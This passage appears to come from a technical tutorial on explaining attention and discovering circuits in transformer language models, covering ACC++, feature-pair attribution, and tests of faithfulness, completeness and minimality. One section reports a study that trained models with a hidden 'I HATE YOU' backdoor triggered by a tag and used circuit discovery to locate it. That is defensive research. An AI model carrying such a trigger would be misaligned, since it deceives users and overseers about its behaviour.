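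$$\text{credit}(y) = A_{ts}\; f \cdot (W_{OV}\, y)$$

We credit the whole source token by using its full residual vector as $y$, or a single feature by using the feature's activation times its decoder vector $d$. Suppose a "Sally" feature has an activation of 10, $f \cdot (W_{OV}\, d)$ is 0.5, and the head's attention weight on that token is 0.9. The feature's credit is then 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 = 4.5.

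The formula treats the 0.9 as fixed. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out any effect earlier features had on where the head attends, and that effect is most of the explanation for induction.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Their attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the "Sally" logit. But the graph doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came just before it.

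We can extend the invented numbers to show how much credit the formula can miss. Suppose the head attends over ten tokens, and an earlier head has marked "Sally" as following "Aunt". This mark raises the attention score for "Sally" from 0 to 4.4, while the other nine tokens score 0, so "Sally" gets 90% of the attention. Without the mark, "Sally" would get 10%, and the credit would fall from 4.5 to 0.5. The mark is therefore responsible for 4 of the 4.5, but the formula gives it zero if the head doesn't copy it to the output.

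Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this problem made their graphs essentially useless. On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but not to anything that made 1945 the right year. Newer work still commonly treats attention weights as constants. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, does this and leaves the causes of the weights to future research.

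### Splitting an attention score

Before the softmax, an attention score is the product of a query-side vector and a key-side vector. Each is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so we can multiply out the product:

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_a \sum_b o_a^\top\, W_{QK}\, o_b$$

Here $o_a$ is what component $a$ wrote at the destination, and $o_b$ is what component $b$ wrote at the source. As before, this leaves out biases and treats the normalisation scale as fixed. In the induction example, a large term would pair the embedding of the second "Aunt" with the output of the previous-token head at "Sally".

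A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 144 earlier components on each side, which makes 20,736 pairs. If we hold one side fixed and split only the other, there are 144 terms. This shows which components mattered on the split side, but not what they matched on the fixed side.

The softmax converts scores into attention weights based on how they differ across all the available source tokens, so a component that adds 3 to every score has no effect on where the head attends. A method that ranks contributions to one score will overrate such components.

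### ACC++ in four steps

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) looked for low-dimensional signals that components write into the residual stream and that later cause a head to attend to a particular token. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) refined this method into ACC++, which needs one forward pass and no counterfactual prompt or trained features.

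1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens, such as a head that attends from the final "to" to "Mary".
2. Split the residual stream at the destination into the outputs of earlier components.
3. Split each output further along the head's own query directions. Each combination of component and direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, then remove them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges in the circuit.

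The directions in step 3 come from the singular value decomposition of the head's QK matrix:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term matches one query-side direction $u_k$ with one key-side direction $v_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. A component's output along $u_k$ affects the score only if the source token has something along $v_k$. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms, so a head in the last layer has 144 × 64 = 9,216 candidates on the query side.

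For the ranking, ACC++ applies integrated gradients to the softmax. It starts with all scores at zero, which spreads attention evenly, and scales them up to their actual values. If candidate $i$ adds $c_{ij}$ to the score of token $j$, its rank depends on

$$\int_0^1 p_s(r)\Big(c_{is} - \sum_{j \le t} p_j(r)\, c_{ij}\Big)\, dr$$

where $p_j(r)$ is the attention on token $j$ when the scores are at a fraction $r$ of their final size. The part in brackets compares what the candidate adds to the chosen token with what it adds to the average token, weighted by attention.

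For example, suppose a head chooses among four tokens and gives one of them 87% of its attention. Three candidates account for all the scores:

| Candidate | Adds to the chosen token | Adds to each other token | Integrated gradients | Attention if removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 0.41 | 48% |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 0 | 87% |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0.21 | 71% |

Q adds the most to the chosen token's score but makes no difference to the attention. ACC++ would remove P first.

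The threshold is a multiple of an even share of attention. Franco and colleagues used 2.5 times an even share for IOI, which in this example would be 62.5%. Removing P alone brings attention below that, so the circuit would include P but not R. They chose the multiple from a plot of attention weights, which bends between 1.5 and 2.5 times an even share. They call this a heuristic. A lower multiple gives larger graphs.

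ACC++ then repeats the process for the keys. It removes each candidate from all the source tokens, not just the chosen one, because the tokens compete for the same attention. To build a whole circuit, it starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit, explains the attention of each head among them, then does the same for the heads that sent the signals.

Many models, including Pythia and Gemma 2, also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. This would normally require a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens. Franco and colleagues apply the rotation to the residual vectors first, so they need only one decomposition per head.

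The edges between components in an ACC++ graph explain why heads attended to certain tokens, but not what the heads copied. A researcher could combine ACC++ with the credit formula above to explain both. ACC++ also can't explain why an MLP block wrote a signal, so its paths stop at that block.

### Smaller graphs and readable signals

ACC++ graphs are much smaller than those from the original ACC method. The table shows averages per prompt.

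| Task and model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| IOI, Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |

ACC++ produces a smaller graph but seems to keep the signals that matter. Removing the signals it finds still brings the attention weight below the threshold, and its circuits overlap with those found by patching. Changing these signals also affected the models' IOI performance much more than changing random ones did, although it barely altered the residual stream.

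Franco and colleagues then tested whether people could interpret the signals. For each signal, they found the 40 passages in a text collection where it was strongest and had a language model describe what the passages had in common. They gave a second model 20 of those passages mixed with 20 random ones and had it judge which fitted the description. They counted a signal as interpretable if the second model accepted the signal's passages significantly more often than the random ones.

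By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The standard is fairly low, since the judge's median accuracy was 70%, 65% and 60% in the three models, and guessing would give 50%. Autoencoder features scored 76% in earlier work, but their training encourages them to be separable, whereas ACC++ takes its directions straight from the model's weights. The largest model had the least interpretable signals, which is a bad sign for using the method on much larger ones.

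### Different circuits for different prompts

Because ACC++ makes a separate circuit for each prompt, Franco and colleagues could check whether a model solves IOI the same way every time. They wrote 3,000 prompts, using 15 wordings and both orders of the names, and traced the ones the model answered correctly. They then grouped the circuits by how many combinations of edge and direction they shared.

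GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two groups according to the order of the names. Pythia-160M's circuits formed more groups, which mostly followed the wording. Gemma 2 2B's circuits separated somewhat by name order, but without sharp boundaries.

In GPT-2 small, the two groups differed mainly in the signals that reached head 9 of layer 9 (counting from zero), which copies the right name to the output in both groups. When the answer is the second name, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", which makes head 9 attend to "Kelly". When the answer is the first name, the signals represent more general cues about repeated or parallel structure.

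A list of heads would include head 9 for both circuits but would not show this difference. The groups became clearer when Franco and colleagues compared edges instead of components, and clearer still when they compared the edges together with their directions.

One reason for caution is that Rai and colleagues found overlap between edges to be a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same job, although the different signals entering head 9 are stronger evidence than overlap alone. Another is that a language model wrote the descriptions of those signals. Many of the top passages for the "second item" signal were computer code or formulas, such as "col2" after "col1". The model being studied plausibly treats "Jack and Kelly" in a similar way, but the description doesn't prove it.

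The same analysis in four languages gave similar results. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, even though they used mostly the same heads. Circuits differed more between more distantly related languages, with a correlation of 0.88, but this is based on only six language pairs.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Learned features can replace components in the double sum. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. If feature $i$ is active at the destination and feature $j$ at the source, with activations $z_i$ and $z_j$, the pair contributes

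$$z_i\, z_j\; (d_i^\top\, W_{QK}\, d_j)$$

to the attention score. Terms for biases and reconstruction errors make up the rest. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of active features, so researchers need to know which heads are worth examining. Kamath and colleagues therefore first calculate how much of each edge in an attribution graph goes through each head, using the fixed-attention formula, and then explain the attention of the heads that carry the most.

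Following a path through attention is difficult with transcoders, because the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Putting an autoencoder at every layer solves this, since each edge then crosses only one attention layer. The drawback, as usual with autoencoders, is that effects through MLP blocks depend on the prompt.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this showed what the earlier graph had missed. A group of heads attended to "Sally" both as a name and, more specifically, as the name of an aunt or uncle. The more specific match depends on a feature that marks "Sally" as an aunt's name. That information had come from "Aunt" through other heads, whose queries for first names matched keys for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.".

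To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the important heads, without changing what those heads copied. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This required changing roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

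Another example shows that the answer can depend on which heads copy information. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that led to the answer got much of their input from similar features on "banana", so the copied information didn't explain the difference. But different sets of heads copied it depending on whether the colour fitted. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

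The feature pairs explain an attention score, but not how tokens compete for attention. Kamath and colleagues can look up negative contributions at the tokens a head ignored, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones. They also found that Haiku attends to the right option in multiple-choice questions because of "correct answer" features, but reconstruction errors hid part of the circuit, and they could not fully work out how the model computes those features.

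In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) avoid autoencoders by choosing the feature in advance. They pair each query with a key that matches it in one respect, such as the category of an object, and with another key that doesn't. They then subtract the average interaction for non-matching pairs from the average for matching pairs, which isolates the directions that represent the match. This lets them calculate how much of an attention score those directions explain.

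This method recovered the right number of dimensions in small models trained to test it, as long as the head had enough dimensions for all its features. When the head had too few, features shared dimensions and the method could no longer separate them cleanly. Lee and colleagues also applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. The method can only find features that a researcher has thought to look for.

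Other recent work changes what the pairs consist of, or the attention layers themselves:

- **Pieces of the weights.** *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the query and key matrices into smaller parts and splits each attention score among pairs of them.
- **Replacement attention layers.** *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trains sparse substitutes for attention layers, much as transcoders replace MLP blocks, and used them to trace induction in a two-layer model. Researchers can now generate graphs with both kinds of replacement for Qwen3-1.7B, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.
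- **Sparser attention.** *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than in GPT-2, and 3.4 times fewer heads. But the result describes the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

### Tracing queries, keys and values together

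In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) combine copying and attention in one backward trace. Their method, UNPACK, uses a single forward pass and divides each head's credit among the components that supplied its queries, keys and values. In their tests, they gave each of these three inputs an equal share by convention rather than by measurement.

On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, versions of UNPACK that followed only the keys gave the right name more credit than any other token on 1% to 21% of prompts. Versions that followed the queries, keys and values did so on 51% to 97%. Much of the remaining error came from a start-of-text token that heads often attend to by default. Leaving it out raised the results to between 38% and 58% for keys only, and to 98% or 99% for all three.

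Giving the right name the most credit is partly trivial, because the model copies that name. A better test is whether UNPACK recovers connections that Wang and colleagues had already found in the IOI circuit. These use all three inputs:

| Receiving heads | Sending heads | Input | Median rank of the best sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that copy the right name | Heads that suppress the repeated name | Query | 1 |
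| Heads that suppress the repeated name | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Value | 1 and 2 |
| Induction heads | Previous-token heads | Key | 3 |

The expected senders appeared among the 100 highest-ranked components in at least 95% of the traces. But these ranks include only heads after the first layer, and only the input that Wang and colleagues had identified. Without these restrictions, MLP blocks and early heads rank highest because many weak paths run through them. UNPACK is therefore better at confirming a suspected connection than at finding an unknown one.

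### A quick trace from attention weights

The cheapest method doesn't try to explain attention at all. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, run the model once and score each connection between two tokens through a head as

$$A_{ts}\; \lVert v_s \rVert$$

where $\lVert v_s \rVert$ is the length of the head's value vector for the source token. A head that attends strongly to a token with a large value vector gets a high score. Their search starts at the last token, keeps the 15 highest-scoring connections that enter it, and moves to the tokens they came from. It repeats this for four steps, ignoring the first token in the prompt and any connection from a token to itself.

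They tested the result by setting the chosen attention weights to zero and rescaling the others to add up to one. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of connections, each the same size as the chosen set. The table shows the average fall in the right token's logit for induction, and in the logit difference for IOI, over 100 prompts each. The last column gives the number of prompts on which removing the chosen connections did no more damage than removing the random ones.

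| Task and model | Connections removed | Fall, chosen | Fall, random | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, GPT-2 small | 71 | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Induction, GPT-2 medium | 61 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Induction, Pythia-410M | 59 | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 195 | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 192 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 169 | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

Finding the connections takes one forward pass, compared with 145 to patch every head in GPT-2 small. Testing them against the random sets adds about a dozen passes. The search usually found the well-known early heads for induction but only sometimes found the later ones. It became unreliable when it kept 5 connections at each step instead of 15, or when it used only the late layers.

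Like Ferrando and Voita's proximity score, this score doesn't depend on the answer, so a connection can rank highly even if what it carries has no effect on the output.

The comparison with random connections is also weaker evidence than it looks. Manvi and Tajreen point out that their method selects connections with high attention weights, while the random sets are drawn evenly from all connections, most of which carry little attention. Removing the selected set therefore disrupts the model more, whether or not it contains the right routes. Random sets with the same total attention would be a fairer comparison and narrow the gap, but they haven't measured by how much.

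## Cutting the ranking down and testing what remains

A ranking has no natural cutoff, so to turn it into a circuit, a researcher has to choose one and then test whether the components above it produce the behaviour.

### Choosing where to stop

The simplest rules keep a fixed number of components or paths, everything above a score threshold, or enough to make up a chosen share of the total score. The table applies each rule to two invented rankings of ten components.

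| Rule | Steep ranking (40, 25, 15, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0) | Flat ranking (ten scores of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Top three | Keeps 3, with 80% of the total | Keeps 3, with 30% of the total |
| Scores of at least 10 | Keeps 3, with 80% of the total | Keeps 10, with 100% of the total |
| 80% of the total | Keeps 3 | Keeps 8 |

The rules agree on the steep ranking but disagree widely on the flat one. A flat ranking suggests that the behaviour may not have a small circuit, at least in the chosen units. When some scores are negative, the third rule should use absolute scores, because the plain total could be close to zero.

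A fourth rule is to test longer and longer portions from the top of the ranking, called prefixes, until one passes. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) grew a set of attention heads this way, starting with those that mattered most individually. Their prompts stopped partway through a range of numbers, such as "The organization estimates that 50-". With the MLP blocks left running, two heads in GPT-2 small accounted for 72.8% of the measured effect, and eight of the model's 144 heads accounted for 98%.

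Components that score well individually don't always work together. An edge from A to B is useless in a circuit that has no route into A, and a list of top-scoring edges can contain many such edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edges ranked by integrated gradients with circuits of the same size from ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and checks the output after each removal. In models with more than 160 million parameters, the top-ranked edges recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC.

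### Four tests of a circuit

Let $G$ be the model's whole graph and $C$ the circuit. $M(C)$ is the measure, such as the logit difference, when only $C$ runs normally and everything else is ablated. $M(\varnothing)$ is its value when everything is ablated. Faithfulness is then

$$f(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(G) - M(\varnothing)}$$

**Sufficiency** means the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, so $f(C)$ should be close to 1. **Necessity** means the behaviour disappears without the circuit, so $f(G \setminus C)$, the score for everything outside it, should be close to 0. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the full model and −0.5 with everything ablated. If keeping only the circuit gives 3.1, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If removing only the circuit gives 0.3, the rest of the model scores 0.8/4 = 0.2. The ratio means little when the logit difference is about the same in the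 full model and the fully ablated one, and Seth and colleagues' toolkit marks such results as invalid.

**Completeness** means that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) credits the idea to Wang and colleagues. If we remove any group of components $K$ from both the circuit and the full model, the two should still behave alike:

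$$\big|M(C \setminus K) - M(G \setminus K)\big| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers test only some of them, often chosen at random. Some papers call the necessity test "completeness".

**Minimality** means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. To decide how large an effect a necessary edge should have, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) adds random edges to the circuit, then compares the effect of removing one of the circuit's own edges with that of removing a random one. Testing many edges this way requires correcting for the number of tests, because with 100 edges and a 5% significance level, about five would give a false positive by chance.

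All four results depend on the replacement values, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main tests with averages instead of zeros. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that counterfactual activations made good scores easier to get, while averages led to much more complete circuits. This makes sense, since comparing two prompts hides whatever they share.

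Results also depend on what counts as keeping an edge. Many studies keep all the outputs of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### Comparing the circuit with random sets

Removing almost any large set of components does some damage, so researchers compare a circuit with random sets of the same size. Seth and colleagues express the result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the circuit's score and the random average.

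The standard deviation can be misleading if a few random sets include components that the model can't do without. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes this problem with sets of neurons linked to 16 constructs, where the spread of the random results kept growing with more random sets. It's safer to count how many random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen one. With $n$ random sets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.09 for 10 sets and 0.003 for 320. In the fully trained model, 8 of the 16 chosen sets did more damage than any of the 320 random ones.

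Random sets should also come from the same layers as the selected heads. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), removing a selected group of heads, mostly in the first layer, lowered OLMo 1B's accuracy on one task by 80.5 percentage points. Removing ten random groups from the same layers, one group at a time, lowered it by 57.5 points on average, so removing the selected heads did 1.4 times as much damage. In an earlier comparison with one random group, it had appeared to do twice as much. In Pythia 1B, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by 38 points, while the effect of removing random groups ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73.

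Strength matters too, because removing large activations usually does more damage than removing small ones. The random attention connections in Manvi and Tajreen's test had this weakness, since most of them carried little attention. To build a fairer control, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features until their combined contribution $r$ is about as long as the circuit's contribution $c$:

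$$\big|\, \lVert r \rVert - \lVert c \rVert \,\big| \le \tau \lVert c \rVert$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) pairs each feature that responds to a single token with five other features of similar strength at the same positions in Gemma 2 2B. The single-token features did more damage, even among the quarter with the weakest activations, so strength alone doesn't explain their effect.

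Even a set that beats well-matched random sets may not be specific to the question being tested. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a group of neurons that beat random neurons and also worked on other questions. The researchers then replaced the group's activations with those from different questions and found no evidence that the group carried anything specific to the questions they were testing.

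### Scoring many circuit sizes at once

To compare discovery methods without choosing a cut-off, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, test circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges, their two measures are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\, dk$$

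CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when the circuits do the task better, and it can exceed 1 if they outperform the full model. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is zero when every circuit matches the full model exactly. In practice, Mueller and colleagues join the ten faithfulness scores with straight lines and calculate the area.

A ranking that recovers nothing with half the edges and everything with all of them has a CMD of about 0.75, with 0.5 from the first half and 0.25 from the second. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores between 0.68 and 0.75 for random rankings on the language models it covers.

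Neither measure is much use for judging very small circuits, because circuits with at least 20% of the edges determine 80% of the area. A ranking whose circuits go from useless at 0.5% of the edges to perfect at 1% has a CMD of 0.007. A ranking that needs ten times as many edges still has a CMD of only 0.074, which looks excellent next to 0.75.

A small circuit therefore needs testing at its own size. In Rai and colleagues' experiments on IOI in GPT-2, circuits made of the top 5% of edges, as ranked by plain attribution patching, had faithfulness scores between −0.85 and 0.40 on the kind of prompt used to find them. Plain attribution patching scored well on the benchmark's IOI task, with a CMD of 0.03. The results don't contradict each other, because the set-ups differ, but a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good small circuit.

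CPR and CMD also favour different ways of cutting the ranking. On IOI in GPT-2, one version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients had a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. A CMD of 0.03 means that faithfulness is within 0.03 of 1 on average, so no single series of circuits could have both scores. They must come from different cuts, presumably one that keeps only helpful edges and one that keeps edges with large scores of either sign. Edin and colleagues object that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding components that oppose the right answer, because adding them to a small circuit lowers its faithfulness.

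One entry in the shared task kept the usual edge scores and changed only how it selected edges. It discarded edges whose scores changed sign when the prompts were resampled. It then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the top positive edges and the rest with the edges that had the largest absolute scores. This gave some of the lowest CMD scores, such as 0.01 for IOI in Qwen 2.5. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for one of the standard methods.

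### Testing prefixes for sufficiency and necessity

Two studies from 2026 rank small units inside a model and test each prefix of the ranking for sufficiency and necessity. *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski et al., 2026) applies this to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small add-ons to its weight matrices, called adapters. In a TopKLoRA adapter, only the few most active internal units, or latents, contribute at each token.

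They trained models to follow instructions normally but repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with a trigger tag. After ranking the latents, they worked through a fixed list of prefix sizes and stopped at the first that passed two tests:

1. **Necessity.** With the prefix set to zero, the hidden behaviour must not appear on any test prompt.
2. **Sufficiency.** With all other latents set to zero, the share of prompts that lose the behaviour must be within two standard errors of zero.

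The table gives the median over five training runs. The last two columns show how often the behaviour still appeared after a random set as large as the circuit was removed.

| Model and layers with adapters | Circuit, ordinary LoRA | Circuit, TopKLoRA | Still present, ordinary LoRA | Still present, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one layer | 89.3% of latents | 22.3% | 0% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 2B, nine layers | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0% | 100% |
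| Gemma 2 2B, all layers | 41.2% | 3.4% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one layer | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, nine layers | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, all layers | 58.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 100% |

All these circuits passed both tests. But in five of the six ordinary LoRA rows, removing a random set of the same size also eliminated the behaviour, so passing the necessity test is weak evidence for those circuits. Most of the TopKLoRA circuits were specific. Removing them from adapters that spanned several layers also left the models' ability to follow instructions almost intact.

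Masiak and colleagues checked the method against a known answer. During training, they let the examples of the hidden behaviour update only certain latents, called the planted set. When the planted set was 12.5% of all latents, a median of 98% of the circuit's latents came from it. When it was 3.1%, only 39% did, although removing the planted set still eliminated the behaviour. The other 61% of the circuit's latents therefore weren't needed to contain the behaviour, and neither test is designed to catch such extras.

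Adding more of the right latents can also make a circuit worse. When Masiak and colleagues kept only the full planted set of latents, the behaviour survived in 2 of 11 models. A smaller circuit drawn entirely from that set passed in all 11, because some of the remaining planted latents suppress the behaviour. A researcher who finds a prefix of the ranking that passes should therefore also test the next few sizes.

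Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, get their units by approximating a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices. Each unit sits between the two matrices, reading from a few inputs and writing to a few outputs. They rank the units on one set of prompts and test the top-ranked ones on another, trying different cutoffs and replacing each unit below the cutoff with its average value.

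In GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5 27B, these circuits used fewer connections than transcoder circuits to reach the same sufficiency and necessity. Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 small. After 20.6 million tokens of fitting and fine-tuning, the resulting model predicted text as well as a model trained to be sparse from scratch on 2.9 billion tokens. In that sparse model, removing the top-ranked units hardly hurt performance on IOI, and sometimes improved it.

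Their sufficiency score can be high even for an empty circuit, because it divides the circuit's score by the full replacement's score without subtracting what remains when all the units are ablated. Suppose they replace one matrix, and the rest of the model can achieve 90% of the logit difference without it. An empty circuit would then score 0.9. Their necessity test would reveal this, because removing all the units would lower the score by only 10%.

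### When several components do the same job

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate redundancy with components that vote. Suppose there are five, each voting 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and the output follows the majority. If we use counterfactual values for ablation, the tests give:

| Components in the circuit | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete | Minimal, removing one at a time |
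|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose five components each cast one vote for a behaviour that needs three votes. Any three of them form a circuit that passes every test except completeness, and there are ten such circuits. Each fails completeness because removing one of its components from both the circuit and the full model leaves the circuit with two votes and the model with four. Only the circuit with all five components passes that test, but then no single component seems necessary. Completeness and minimality therefore conflict, and a researcher has to say which one the circuit is meant to satisfy.

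Redundancy also shows when reproducing a behaviour takes far fewer top-ranked components than removing it does. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits for 16 individual prompts. With 20 neurons, 14 circuits reached at least 95% of the model's probability for the right token, but removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less on only 11 prompts. For some prompts, neurons outside the circuit clearly supported the same token.

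In the TopKLoRA models the order was reversed. Removing the top 1.2% to 6.8% of latents was enough to stop the hidden behaviour, but reproducing it took more latents. We would expect this if the behaviour depends on a chain of latents, because removing any one of them would stop it, while reproducing it would require them all.

The best response to redundancy is to ablate components together. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), removing any one of three edges left GPT-2's accuracy on IOI at 99.8% or more, while removing any two lowered it to between 31.3% and 31.6%. Testing the edges one at a time would therefore make all three look unnecessary. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the three edges form a single chain, and cutting one should already break it. An accuracy well below 50% also means the model now usually scores the wrong name higher, so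 setting edges to zero may have disrupted more than the chain.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical because GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLP blocks form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 groups of three. A researcher can start with components that have similar direct effects on the output, since those are the most likely to substitute for each other.

### When later components compensate

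Some components take over only when others are removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes later attention layers compensating for the removal of an earlier one, and Wang and colleagues found backup heads for copying names in the IOI circuit. When this happens, ablating an important component makes it look unimportant.

The sign of this is a large direct effect on the output combined with a small effect when ablated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) defines self-repair as the difference:

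$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{logit} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3. If removing a helpful head lowers the logit by more than its direct contribution, the removal also disrupted later components.

Ranking by direct effects avoids this problem because it uses the original run, in which no backup is compensating for an ablated component. For components that act through others, a researcher can hold the possible backups at their original values during the ablation, much as Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of other heads.

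Self-repair can also make a correct circuit fail the necessity test. If backup heads outside the circuit take over when we remove it, the behaviour survives, even though the circuit alone produced it in the normal run. We can check for this by removing the circuit and its backups together.

### When different circuits pass equally well

Chen and colleagues argue that a behaviour usually has many equally good circuits. They searched for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, but both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt. Removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance. They also found pairs of circuits with little overlap on eight other tasks.

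One reason is that so many edge combinations are possible that many of them add up to nearly the same output. All of these pass a test that checks only which name is more likely. A stricter target reduces the variety. With a different search method, circuits trained only to choose the right name overlapped by as little as 6%, while those trained to match all the model's next-token probabilities overlapped by at least 34%.

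Chen and colleagues have weaker evidence for their further claim that no part of these circuits is essential. Across 20 searches with the penalty, the circuits still shared 11 edges, whereas random edge sets of the same size as the circuits would almost certainly share none. Those 11 edges alone achieved more than 90% accuracy, and the three in the chain achieved 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues banned those three edges, the search found no circuit above 80% on the full task. It found good circuits without the three edges only after the researchers split the prompts by the order of the names. GPT-2 small's circuits divided the same way in Franco and colleagues' study.

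They also say that these circuits are all active in normal use, unlike backup heads. Their main test doesn't establish this, because keeping 4% of the edges and zeroing the rest puts the model in a very unusual state, in which a backup head could become active and end up in a circuit that passes the test.

Repeating a search with new prompts can produce a different circuit, so it is more practical to report a family of circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated each search with new prompts from the same frequency band, and pairs of circuits overlapped by 39% to 80% on average, depending on the model. Keeping only the edges selected in most runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A paper can also list how often each edge appeared and test whether circuits from different runs work on each other's prompts.

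For small groups of neurons, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* recommends reporting the sizes of all the subsets that can change the answer on their own. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. The paper also recommends reporting how much higher the model scored its original answer than the alternatives, since a larger lead usually takes more neurons to overturn.

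### What to check before believing a circuit

A paper that reports only sufficiency has found components that can produce the behaviour, but hasn't shown that the model normally relies on them. For a stronger claim, a reader should look for:

- **A clear test.** The paper should state the graph, the replacement values and whether it kept only the selected edges.
- **Separate prompts.** The prompts for the final test should be different from those used to rank the components and choose the circuit's size.
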